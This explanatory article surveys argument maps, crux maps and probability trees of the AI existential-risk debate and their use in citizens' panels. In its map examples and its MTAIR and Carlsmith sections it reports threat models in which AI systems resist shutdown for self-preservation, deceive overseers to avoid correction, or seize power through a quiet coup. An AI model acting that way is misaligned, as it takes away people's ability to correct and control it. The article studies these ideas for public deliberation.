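# Crux maps and argument maps of AI risk disagreement for public deliberation

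## What argument maps and crux maps are

An argument map is a diagram of the claims in a dispute, with links showing which claims support or attack others. A crux map marks which of those claims drive the disagreement, and for whom. Logicians began drawing argument maps in the nineteenth century and lawyers early in the twentieth, mostly to teach reasoning or to sort evidence. More recently, researchers have mapped the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Ordinary citizens also have a stake in that dispute, and some may sit on a panel that has to advise a government about it.

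Such a panel would hear experts whose estimates cover nearly the whole scale. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero. Averages are of limited help. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience, who had chosen to attend, averaged 50.5% on a similar question.

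People also mean different things by the figure, which they often call p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing one, and that "doom" may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Nobody can tell whether that 3% contradicts the researchers' 5%, because the researchers' question included disempowerment and set no date. Even when two experts answer the same question, a citizen who sees only their numbers can't tell which claim about the world to look into.

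### The parts of an argument map

Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using computer-aided argument mapping to teach reasoning*, set out the usual conventions for argument maps. The conclusion goes at the top, with reasons and objections below it. A reason is made of one or more premises, and an objection is a reason against a claim. A reply to an objection is called a rebuttal. In the small map below, written out in words, "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

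- Conclusion: Advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century.
  - Premise: People build very capable AI systems.
  - Premise: Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
  - Premise: People fail to stop them.
    - Objection: People can always turn off a system that misbehaves.
      - Rebuttal: A capable system with a goal of its own will prevent people from turning it off.

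The three premises form a single reason because they support the conclusion only together. If nobody builds very capable systems, it hardly matters what goals those systems would have had. A mapper can test for this by removing one premise and checking whether the others still support the conclusion. An independent reason supports the conclusion on its own. For instance, the argument that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen that kills nearly everyone would support the same conclusion even if no AI system ever escaped human control.

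The distinction determines how much of a map an objection affects. If people can always turn off a misbehaving system, the reason about runaway machines gives the conclusion no support, even though two of its premises may be true, but the argument about the pathogen is unaffected. Davies and colleagues observe that students who read a debate in prose tend to count mistakes and turn against the side that made more of them. A map makes it easier to see that a bad reason neither supports a conclusion nor counts against it.

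Each box holds one claim, written as a full sentence that could be true or false. A "because" inside a box hides a step of reasoning. For example, if a rebuttal says that a system would prevent people from turning it off, the reason, that it cannot reach its goal once it is off, belongs in a separate box under the rebuttal. AI safety researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that advanced systems will tend to share certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals.

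*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a more careful version of the objection, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which says that humanity will have several separate opportunities to prevent the threat from materializing. The paper finds this too weak to justify giving the risk a lower priority. A successful rebuttal would remove one objection to the premise that people will fail to stop the systems, but it would not prove that premise, since a machine could resist and lose.

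Most arguments also rest on premises that nobody states, and mappers write these in square brackets. Davies and colleagues teach two rules for finding them. Their Rabbit Rule forbids pulling a conclusion out of a hat: every important term in it must appear in some premise. The small map breaks this rule, because "existential catastrophe" occurs in none of its three premises. Two more could close the gap:

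- [If people fail to stop such systems, humanity permanently loses control of its future.]
- [A permanent loss of control is a collapse from which humanity does not recover.]

The Holding Hands Rule requires that any term in a premise that is missing from the conclusion appear in at least two premises, as "loss of control" does here.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), for example, reconstructs an argument by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who dismisses fears of AI destroying humanity. Andreessen holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The reconstruction adds a premise he left unstated, that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. A reader who thinks it plainly dangerous to build machines more capable than people can accept his principle but reject the added premise, and so need not accept that these claims require extraordinary proof.

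### Facts, values and cruxes

Whether some systems will pursue goals that nobody intended is an empirical question that tests on AI systems can help answer. The last bracketed premise is a value premise, because two people could agree on every detail of a future in which humans live comfortably under machines they no longer control and still disagree about whether humanity has collapsed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise separates the claim that humans will permanently lose power from the claim that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. The distinction matters a great deal for a citizens' panel, because a machine-learning expert knows more than the members do about how AI systems behave but has no special authority on which futures would be acceptable. Value premises can also concern standards of proof. *Why They Disagree*, for example, classifies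 Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof as "evaluative".

A crux is a claim or question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question. People easily confuse cruxes with disputed claims, so the example below uses numbers to show the difference. Ana and Ben are invented, and so are their estimates. Both accept the two bracketed premises and consider only the route to catastrophe on the small map. Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true.

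| Claim | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| People build very capable AI systems this century | 95% | 90% |
| Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended | 80% | 70% |
| People fail to stop them | 40% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe by this route (product) | 30% | 0.6% |

Nearly all of the disagreement between Ana and Ben comes from their figures for the failure to stop the systems. If Ben adopted Ana's figures for whether the systems are built and for their goals, his total would rise from 0.6% to about 0.8%. If he adopted only her figure for the failure to stop them, it would rise to 25%. If Ana adopted Ben's figure for that claim, her total would fall from 30% to 0.8%.

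Suppose they also disagree about when people will build very capable systems, with Ana expecting them by 2030 and Ben by 2080. Settling this would not change either's view on the main question, because both dates fall within the century. The date is therefore disputed but is not a crux for either of them. Ana and Ben almost agree about whether people will build such systems at all, yet that question is a crux for Ana, whose estimate would drop from 30% to zero if she learned that the answer was no. Ben's estimate would fall by only half a percentage point.

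Survey data can suggest where experts have their cruxes. Field asked 111 people with a background in AI to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", AI safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. On the statement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, they averaged 3.71 and 3.35. So the two groups roughly agree on a claim close to the rebuttal in the small map, but disagree about the objection it is supposed to answer. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, and only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Even with a better sample, a gap in ratings would show only that a claim is disputed. To learn whether it is a crux, someone has to ask the respondents what would change their minds.

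Most published estimates give only the bottom row of such a table. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the figure into four component probabilities of its own and adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has asked experts to estimate them.

### Where the different kinds of map came from

The modern argument map owes much to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who published *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. Buckingham Shum reproduces Toulmin's best-known diagram in *The Roots of Computer Supported Argument Visualization*. In the diagram's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the datum), so he is certainly a British subject (the claim). This step relies on the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin called the rule a warrant and the statutes behind it the backing. The warrant plays the same role as a bracketed premise in a modern map. Toulmin used "rebuttal"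 to mean an exception to the rule, such as Harry's having become an American, while later mappers use the word for a reply to an objection.

Software made large maps practical. The Australian philosopher Tim van Gelder released Reason!Able with Andy Bulka in 2000 and later developed Rationale, which lets users move claims around and try out different structures. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument mapping tools*, he required a map to make the evidential relationships among claims "wholly explicit". He was often concerned with a single decision. *Enhancing Deliberation Through Computer Supported Argument Visualization* (van Gelder, 2003), for example, begins with the Governor General of Australia pondering whether to resign.

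An issue map has a question at the top where an argument map has a conclusion. Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel proposed the format in 1970 under the name Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS. Rittel had in mind what he called wicked problems, where the parties cannot agree what the problem is and there are better and worse solutions but no correct one. Under each issue, people post possible answers, called positions, and attach arguments for and against them. An argument can also suggest a new issue. For example, the positions on "Should governments limit the training of the most powerful AI systems?" might be "yes, by licence", "no" and "only after a serious accident". An argument map with a single conclusion would have to favour one of these from the start. *Improving Online Deliberation with Argument Network Visualization* (De Liddo and Buckingham Shum, 2013) describes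 the Evidence Hub, an online discussion tool that uses a modified version of this format, with green links for support and red for challenge. A drawback of a basic IBIS map is that it treats each argument as a single unit for or against, so a reader cannot see which of its premises has failed.

The largest early map of a dispute about AI covered whether computers can think, rather than AI risk. Robert Horn and his colleagues published it in 1998 as a set of wall charts. Yoshimi, who worked on the project, recalls in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004) that the team read over 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors, which it sorted into 77 regions such as "Can Computers be Creative?". Each box on the charts briefly summarizes a whole argument, and Yoshimi notes that one could draw a separate argument map of the premises behind any box. Links show whether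 one argument supports, disputes or reinterprets another. All the branches lead up to the main question at the top, called the root question.

Horn aimed at neutrality, but in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (1998) he grants that the maps are to some extent interpretive. He also reports that many scholars who saw them asked what the answer was. The paper lists eleven criteria for including an argument. Horn's team left out arguments that had appeared only in e-mails or online newsgroups. It also left out tentative arguments, on the ground that cartographers rarely draw a road that "may exist". Those two rules would exclude a great deal of the AI risk debate, much of which has taken place on blogs and forums among people who offer probabilities rather than conclusions. Yoshimi also leaves out concessions, because they add no new argument. But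 concessions are some of the best evidence of what would change a person's mind, so a map without them omits evidence that a reader looking for cruxes needs.

A probability tree splits an outcome into separate paths and gives each a probability. The table for Ana and Ben is one path of such a tree. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known example for AI. One version of its argument has three steps: it becomes feasible to build highly capable planning systems; it is much harder to build safe ones than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy; and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities and got about 5%. With low-end and high-end estimates for the premises, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%, because modest disagreements compound quickly when they all push the result in the same direction. The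 figure covers only paths that centre on misaligned systems seeking power, so it leaves out others, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

The central idea of the crux map comes from "double crux", a conversation method developed by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien wrote CFAR's public explanation of it. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about and that is crucial for both. The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false, and the other would accept A on learning that B is true. In Sabien's example, the disagreement is about school uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Finding B is progress even before anyone checks it, because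 both people now agree on what the answer depends on. Ideally, B is also concrete enough to investigate.

CFAR admits that the search for cruxes is the weakest part of its teaching, and the method requires good faith and candour that public opponents may not bring. Some people also have no single crux. Sabien imagines someone with eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough to sustain their view. A map that marked only single claims as cruxes would show no cruxes for that person. Crux marks also differ in kind from support links, which relate two claims and hold for every reader. A crux mark records what would change a particular person's mind, so a mapper who has not asked that person is guessing.

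### Where a map could enter a citizens' panel

A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly. Organisers typically invite people at random, then select from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. Over several weekends, the members read briefing material, question experts and advocates, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations, which in most cases are only advisory. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had a chair and 99 members chosen this way. It recommended changing the constitution's provisions on abortion, and voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum.

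A map could first help in the briefing. Members who know only that one expert expects 30% and another less than 1% might learn from a page like Ana and Ben's table that both expect very capable systems but disagree about whether people could stop them. Experimenters have tested whether readers learn more from a map than from ordinary text. The organisers would also choose the root question before any member had spoken, and a panel that starts from "Will AI cause a catastrophe this century?" will spend its weekends differently from one that starts from "Which harms from AI should the government act on?"

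Crux marks should matter most when members question experts. Witnesses have perhaps an hour, and asking Ana and Ben when very capable systems will arrive would have wasted it, because their disagreement doesn't depend on the date. A member using the map could ask Ben what evidence would persuade him that people might be unable to turn a system off, then ask Ana what would persuade her that they could. Members would also learn something if a witness said the map had marked the wrong claim as the crux.

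When the panel drafts its recommendations, it is usually deciding what to do, and an issue map suits that better than an argument map. Members could link each proposal to the claims it depends on. For example, a majority might back emergency shutdown rules for large data centres because it doubts that companies could stop a misbehaving system on their own. A minister who read this would know which later evidence should reopen the decision. Members might also split over a question of values, such as whether a comfortable life under machine control would count as a catastrophe. More witnesses could not settle that, so the panel could record the split and how many members took each side.

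## Maps drawn by AI risk researchers

AI safety researchers drew the first maps of the AI risk dispute while taking part in it. They drew for colleagues who already took the danger seriously, which affected what they included and felt free to leave out. More recent maps are open to anyone with a web browser. In one published in 2026, two people can enter their own probabilities and see which of their differences matter most.

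### Cottier and Shah's diagram of hypotheses

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps fifteen disputed hypotheses about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends, or at least try to. Each hypothesis is a question in a box. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from the boxes to other hypotheses, scenarios in which AI goes wrong, and approaches a researcher might take. The reader answers a question, follows the matching arrow and checks any reason written next to it.

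One box, "Agentive AGI?", concerns whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal without limit. Cottier and Shah define AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost every economically relevant mental task. A researcher who answers yes has reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a mathematical proof of safety before anyone runs it. A researcher who expects a collection of specialised AI services can rely more on fixing problems as they appear. The answer "Defer" suits people who think nobody yet understands agency well enough to say. Cottier and Shah judge this question a strong crux between the two approaches.

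The arrows are looser than the links in an argument map. They stand for evidence or a soft relation between ideas, so a reader can accept the box at one end and reject the box at the other without contradiction. Cottier and Shah warn against following an arrow blindly. When a reader suggested a different arrow, the reply was that the connection might make sense but was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow may therefore mean that Cottier and Shah thought two ideas were unrelated, or only that they had no room for it.

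For a citizens' panel, the missing premises are a bigger problem than the missing arrows. Cottier and Shah left out claims that seemed important but uncontroversial within the AI safety community. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. Another is that people will deploy AI in settings where a mistake could be catastrophic. Researchers who agree on these points don't need the map to include them. But a citizen who suspects that a truly intelligent machine would be wise enough not to harm anyone rejects a premise the map leaves out, and so can't use the map to find the source of the disagreement.

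The diagram is also limited to accidents. One reader pointed out that it leaves out the deliberate misuse of AI and the ways AI might make nuclear war more likely. The same reader proposed a non-technical crux, which is whether AI developers will be careful by default. Some researchers expect developers to fix safety problems properly, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Others expect hasty patches, because a company bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. The reply accepted this as a real crux and added that the scope partly reflected personal interest, and that there might be too little writing on misuse to map.

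### MTAIR and the attempt to add numbers

In July 2021 a team that included Cottier began publishing a much larger version through a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk, or MTAIR. David Manheim (2021) writes in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* that the project aimed to map the cruxes in debates about catastrophic risk and to turn the map into software that could take in probabilities. The team drew the map by hand from the literature, which later projects have tried to do with language models.

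*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a model that begins with analogies and general prior beliefs about AI. The model then covers the routes to high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay) and how quickly such systems would improve. Other modules cover whether training could produce systems that pursue their own objectives, how much different kinds of safety research would help, and how AI might lead to bad outcomes.

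*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, by Cottier, Eth and Martin, describes the part where these modules come together. One of that part's two main outputs is a takeover, which requires that the leading AI project gain enough power to neutralise any opposition and that this project be misaligned. The AI itself is misaligned if somebody builds a high-level system, nobody finds a way to align it in advance, and nobody can correct it afterwards. Correction is less likely if the system deceives its overseers or if progress is very fast. The project can also count as misaligned because of the people running it, even if the AI does exactly what they want. A reader who comes to expect slower progress can trace the effect through this structure, from a better chance of correction to a lower chance of catastrophe.

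The other output is a loss of control in which no single project or coalition wins. Many AI systems might pursue slightly wrong targets until civilisation is beyond repair, or they might together seize power from humans. Competition between people who use perfectly obedient AI could also destroy most of what those people value. In every case the model stops at a point of no return and doesn't cover the catastrophe itself.

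Cottier and colleagues say that the logic of their map is more black-and-white than they think justified, that it ignores recovery from a temporary loss of control, and that it leaves out worlds where some advanced systems are aligned and others are not. Their treatment of safety research was only approximate. The module on whether advanced AI would behave like a goal-maximising agent was still in progress, and the published posts do not cover it. Cottier and Shah had called essentially the same question a strong crux two years earlier.

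Getting probabilities from experts proved even harder. Manheim explains in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* that asking experts when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is no use if they understand the term differently or reject it. The team therefore started with pile sorting, a method from anthropology. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the choices while an interviewer asks questions. Experts can add cards or put copies of one card in several groups. The team had tried this on its own members but not yet on outside experts, and had not worked out how to summarise the results. The 2022 report describes software that could accept probabilities, but not a model containing the considered estimates of people on both sides.

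A working model with expert numbers appeared in August 2023, but it was far smaller. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) built it around a six-step version of Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Users set a slider for each step, the model multiplies the six values, and users can compare the result with those of the reviewers whom the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median was 9.15%. Users can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of extinction have been wrong.

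Martin and colleagues hoped that a shared model would calm the argument, and they had a precedent in a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had fought for decades over what to do with the platforms. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations backed the same plan, and the state legislature passed it into law. The comparison is limited because those organisations were choosing among known options for existing structures, while the AI dispute concerns events that have never happened before. Martin and colleagues note that AI experts may give probabilities of 15% and 80% for the same event, a gap that would be very odd among meteorologists forecasting rain.

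Participants in a workshop on the model also found a problem with one of Carlsmith's steps, which requires AI systems to cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars before they take over completely. They thought this fit awkwardly with a quiet coup, in which systems gain power through manipulation and economic pressure. Someone who expects that kind of takeover could give the step a low probability and end up with a low total risk estimate.

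### Tables and lists from AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made *A mapping of claims about AI risk*, a spreadsheet that lines up related claims from fourteen sources published between 2008 and 2023. Writers on AI risk often use different words for similar ideas. Stephen Omohundro wrote in 2008 about "basic AI drives," for example, which others discuss as instrumental convergence. A reader can find a claim from Carlsmith's report and look along the row for the closest matches in other sources. The group cautions that the matches are approximate, and that a step in one author's argument may be paired with an item in another's list of problems. The spreadsheet doesn't show which claims are right, and it lacks the skeptics' vocabulary because all fourteen sources treat AI as a source of danger.

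The skeptics' arguments do appear in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which may be the easiest of these maps for a newcomer to read. Each entry has a name, a short chain of premises and a few counterarguments. Most also list people who have discussed the argument favourably. The "second species" argument, for instance, is that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, that any species with greater abilities would dominate humans in the same way, and that AI will in effect be such a species, so AI will dominate humans. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

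The list covers a wider range than Cottier and Shah's diagram. Besides agents with bad goals, it includes AI that helps people develop other dangerous technologies, events moving too fast for human choice, and people who use AI to bring about a future most others would hate. It also includes an argument from expert opinion, with the objection that most of the experts have shown no skill at forecasting.

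As in a basic IBIS map, each counterargument attaches to the argument as a whole, and the reader has to work out where it applies. The objection about elephants and beetles casts doubt on the first premise of the second-species argument. But one objection to the argument about competent agents with bad goals is that the same reasoning would make corporations an existential risk. This objection denies none of the premises. It suggests that something must be wrong with the argument because it proves too much, and the reader has to find the fault.

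The number of arguments is also a poor guide to the number of separate paths to catastrophe, because, as AI Impacts notes, several of the ten describe the same path to the same catastrophe in different terms. Refuting the second-species argument might hardly change the overall risk, since the argument about competent agents could still support much the same conclusion. The only estimates of the risk on the list are the experts' medians, such as 0.4% to 5%, in the entry on expert opinion. The list gives no probabilities for individual premises and marks no cruxes.

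### The 2026 map of the doom debate

*We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, presents a probability tree that anyone can fill in. The team of nine built it at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and posted it in May 2026. They wanted a structure that every side could accept, and concluded that each part would have to be a mathematical statement.

The statement they chose is the law of total probability. Let E be the event people fear and A the set of possible worlds in which AI makes E more likely. Then

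P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A).

This formula holds for any way of dividing up the future, even if A is the set of worlds in which the leading AI company has its headquarters in California. Readers can therefore accept the formula without agreeing that the mapper has picked a useful division, and the choice of division can influence what they conclude.

The basic tree splits possible futures at four points. The second split applies only to futures where AI worsens the danger, the third only to those where a single AI causes most of it, and the fourth only to those where that AI has an internal model of the danger.

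| Branching point | The tree continues if | The branch ends if |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI drive the danger? | AI makes the danger more likely | AI leaves the danger unchanged or reduces it |
| One AI or several? | Most of the danger comes from a single AI | Most of it comes from several |
| Does that AI have an internal model of the danger? | It has one | It has none, like a simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power trusts to retaliate |
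| Does it expect the danger to occur? | It does, as in the usual stories of misaligned superintelligence | It does not, perhaps because it has made a mistake |

The tree has four splits and five end points. A user who fills in the whole tree gives a probability for each split and a probability of catastrophe at each end point. Someone with no opinion about an AI's internal model can set a figure higher up the tree, which overrides everything below it. The lines between boxes are thicker when they lead to more probable worlds. A newcomer could easily misread a thick line as a sign of danger, when it can lead to a quite safe world.

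Users can also change four labels. The first names the danger, such as an existential catastrophe, the death of everyone or the release of a bioweapon. The second gives the timeframe, such as ten or thirty years, and the third names the person whose view it is. The fourth records whether the figures come only from that person's own model of how events will unfold (the "inside view") or also allow for considerations such as the possibility that the model is wrong (the "outside view"). Changing a label doesn't change the figures, so anyone who switches from extinction to a bioweapon has to reconsider every figure.

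Herrington and colleagues say that before drawing the tree, they had not thought much about powerful and otherwise well-aligned systems that cause a catastrophe by mistake. Splitting the branches made them notice that they had assumed a dangerous AI must intend harm, and they now consider a catastrophe by mistake much more likely than they did before. This benefit came from building the map, and someone who only fills in the boxes may not get it.

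### Measuring a crux

The site has two ways to find which numbers matter. Sensitivity analysis measures how fast the total changes as each of one person's numbers changes. Crux analysis compares two people by putting one person's number into the other's tree and measuring how far the total moves, the same kind of swap that showed where Ana and Ben disagreed.

An invented example with only the first branch shows how they work. It has two people, A and B.

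| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the world is AI-driven | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it is | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it is not | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.404 | 0.052 |

A's total is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.404. B's is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.052. The gap is 0.352, or about 35 percentage points.

Sensitivity analysis shows that B's total depends most on the chance of catastrophe in a world that is *not* AI-driven, because B thinks such a world is 60% likely. Raising that chance by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to the total, while the same increase for an AI-driven world adds 0.4. But A and B both put the chance of catastrophe in a world that is not AI-driven at 0.02, so it contributes nothing to their disagreement, and crux analysis gives it a bar of zero length. An organiser who used B's sensitivities to choose a debate topic would therefore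 pick the only number on which A and B agree.

Crux analysis gives these results for the numbers on which they differ:

| Number exchanged | A adopts B's number | B adopts A's number |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the world is AI-driven | 0.404 falls to 0.212, a move of 0.192 | 0.052 rises to 0.084, a move of 0.032 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it is | 0.404 falls to 0.084, a move of 0.320 | 0.052 rises to 0.212, a move of 0.160 |
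| Sum of the two moves | 0.512 | 0.192 |

The size of a crux depends on whose tree is used to measure it. If B persuades A about the danger in AI-driven worlds, A's total drops by 0.320, which closes about nine tenths of the gap between their totals. If A persuades B on the same point, B's total rises by only half as much. Their estimates of this danger differ by 0.4, but the difference counts only in AI-driven worlds, which A thinks are twice as likely as B does. The effects are even more unequal for the probability of AI-driven worlds. A thinks these worlds are far more dangerous than others, so their probability greatly affects A's total. B thinks they are only somewhat more dangerous, so accepting A's probability would move B's total by only three percentage points.

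The parts also don't add up to the gap of 0.352. A's two moves total 0.512, and B's total 0.192. This is because the tree multiplies the two numbers, so each concession changes the effect of the other. If A gives way first on the danger in AI-driven worlds and then on their probability, the first step closes 0.320 of the gap and the second only 0.032. In the opposite order, the steps close 0.192 and 0.160. Averaging the two orders gives 0.240 for the danger and 0.112 for the probability. These averages do add up to the gap, but neither is the amount by which a single concession would move A or B. A statement such as "two thirds of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI would be" therefore depends on how the gap is divided as well as on what A and B believe.

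On the site, each number has a green bar for the first person's move and an amber bar for the second's. In Herrington and colleagues' example, the two people put the chance of catastrophe in worlds with several dangerous AIs at 10% and 15%. If the first adopts 15%, their total moves by 2.2 percentage points, and if the second adopts 10%, theirs moves by 2.4. The bars are nearly equal because the two people think such worlds about equally likely, at 44% and 48% (each move divided by the five-point gap). If they disagreed more about how likely such worlds are, the size of the crux would differ more between them.

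A bar points left when agreeing on that number would push the totals further apart. This happens when the person who is more worried overall is less worried on that point. For example, if A put the chance of a catastrophe without AI at 0.01 and B put it at 0.05, A would become slightly more pessimistic overall by adopting B's number.

The first branch is difficult to interpret, and the team admits to having argued about it. A third person, C, might be certain that AI makes a catastrophe at least slightly more likely and put the total risk at 5.2%. C would enter 1 for the chance that the world is AI-driven and 0.052 for the danger if it is. C and B have the same total but different cruxes with A. A's total falls by 0.192 if A adopts B's first number, but rises by 0.096, away from C's total, if A adopts C's. B and C may hold almost the same view and merely have understood "AI-driven" differently.

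Crux analysis also assumes that a person can change one number without changing the others. But evidence that made A much less worried about AI-driven worlds would probably also make A doubt that AI was driving the danger. The bars therefore show the effect of conceding a single number rather than of learning a fact. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has used a different measure, value of information, based on how much people expect the answer to a question to change their belief.

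The site also lets people who are unsure of their figures enter ranges. If A gave 0.7 to 0.9 for the first number, 0.4 to 0.6 for the second and 0.01 to 0.03 for the third, the "worst case" setting would combine all the low ends and all the high ends, giving a total between 28% and 54%. The "independent" setting treats the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles and draws many random values, on the view that A is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction every time. That would give a range of roughly 31% to 50%. Herrington and colleagues generally recommend the second setting, but it assumes that errors in the numbers are independent, and someone who is too pessimistic about one number may well be too pessimistic about the others.

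### Objections and borrowed names

Several readers of the 2026 post liked the design but disagreed with the branches. One asked why they left out whether AI progress would be slow or fast, whether current alignment techniques would keep working, and whether governments would start to take the risk of extinction seriously, though the same reader granted that a tree with too many questions becomes unwieldy. The team pointed to the timeframe label and said timelines would be hard to include any other way. But the label, which sets the period to thirty years, covers when a catastrophe might happen. The reader had asked how quickly AI would improve once it became powerful, and people who agree on the thirty years can still disagree completely about that speed.

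The same reader thought the existing branch on whether a superintelligence has an internal model of the catastrophe was basically irrelevant, and suspected it was there to accommodate Yann LeCun. The team replied that they had included it after realising that "AI" covers old-fashioned systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. A system with some idea of what it is doing seemed to them a different kind of danger from one with none. The reader said that superintelligence and specialised systems ought to be treated separately. The team answered that mixing them was a drawback of building one structure for everyone, since some parts will be essential to some people and mean nothing to others.

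That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the claim to find cruxes automatically, because the site can rank only the boxes its makers supplied. Another reader's estimate depended mainly on whether countries would agree to a strong treaty banning dangerous AI development and on how difficult alignment is, and the tree has no box for either. This person could still fill in the tree, but the treaty would have to influence several of the numbers at once, such as the danger from a single AI and the danger from many. Crux analysis would then show several medium-sized disagreements about types of AI instead of one large disagreement about diplomacy.

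The problem is worse for the ready-made worldviews. The site includes presets named after prominent people in the debate, with numbers that an AI system estimated from their public statements. Herrington and colleagues say clearly that the presets are for interest only and that the people named have not endorsed them. But a visitor can load two of them and get an exact-looking list of the cruxes between two famous people. Public statements rarely contain enough information to support such a list. As B and C show, even an exact total is compatible with different numbers inside the tree, and therefore with different cruxes. Members of a citizens' panel might take the list as a record of what the experts think, so the organisers would do better to delete the presets and ask the witnesses to fill in the tree themselves.

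### Other hand-made maps

A similar mismatch between the questions and a user's views affects the *Map of AI Futures*, an interactive flowchart in which users put probabilities on a series of questions and see a chart of the resulting outcomes. Its creator offers it as a conversation starter, and users can share their estimates through a personal link. One user's answers produced an 8.9% chance of extinction and a 1.1% chance of a good future, with nearly all the rest "ambivalent", but the user's own estimates were about 10% for extinction and 88% for utopia. The user wondered whether some key paths were missing or whether the questions didn't quite fit their view of the world.

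Another user identified a specific cause. The flowchart used a single probability for finding a workable solution to alignment, but this user thought the probability would be very different if the world first paused AI development and later resumed it. The creator could have added a branch for this case, but each new branch makes the chart larger and makes more work for the user. The creator has since stopped developing the site for lack of time, and invites others to copy the code and draw their own flowcharts.

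The *Singularity Possibilities Map* is the furthest of these from an argument map. A visitor answers about twenty questions on AI capability, alignment, governance and power, and gets one of 28 futures, with a timeline and short scenes adapted to the visitor's profession. The story is a vivid introduction to the subject, but it shows only one outcome, and a visitor who thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely needs to see both the catastrophe and the more likely futures without one.

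An analyst can use a tree to check whether a person's estimates are coherent. If A accepts the three numbers in the example, A has to accept 0.404, and anyone who rejects the total must revise at least one of the parts. This is a useful check for people who have only ever stated a total. It doesn't show that A arrived at 0.404 this way, or that A would want to argue about these parts. Some of the reviewers in the 2023 model have no result because, as Martin and colleagues report, they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem. A foundation had chosen these reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, and they had opinions about the risk. To find out what those opinions depended on, an analyst would have had to ask them without first giving them a way to divide the problem.

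## Skeptical and concerned forecasters searching for cruxes together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to look for the cruxes themselves. Eleven thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was very unlikely, and eleven considered it a serious possibility. For eight weeks they proposed their own questions about the near future, argued about them, and estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024. Most of the same team wrote a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

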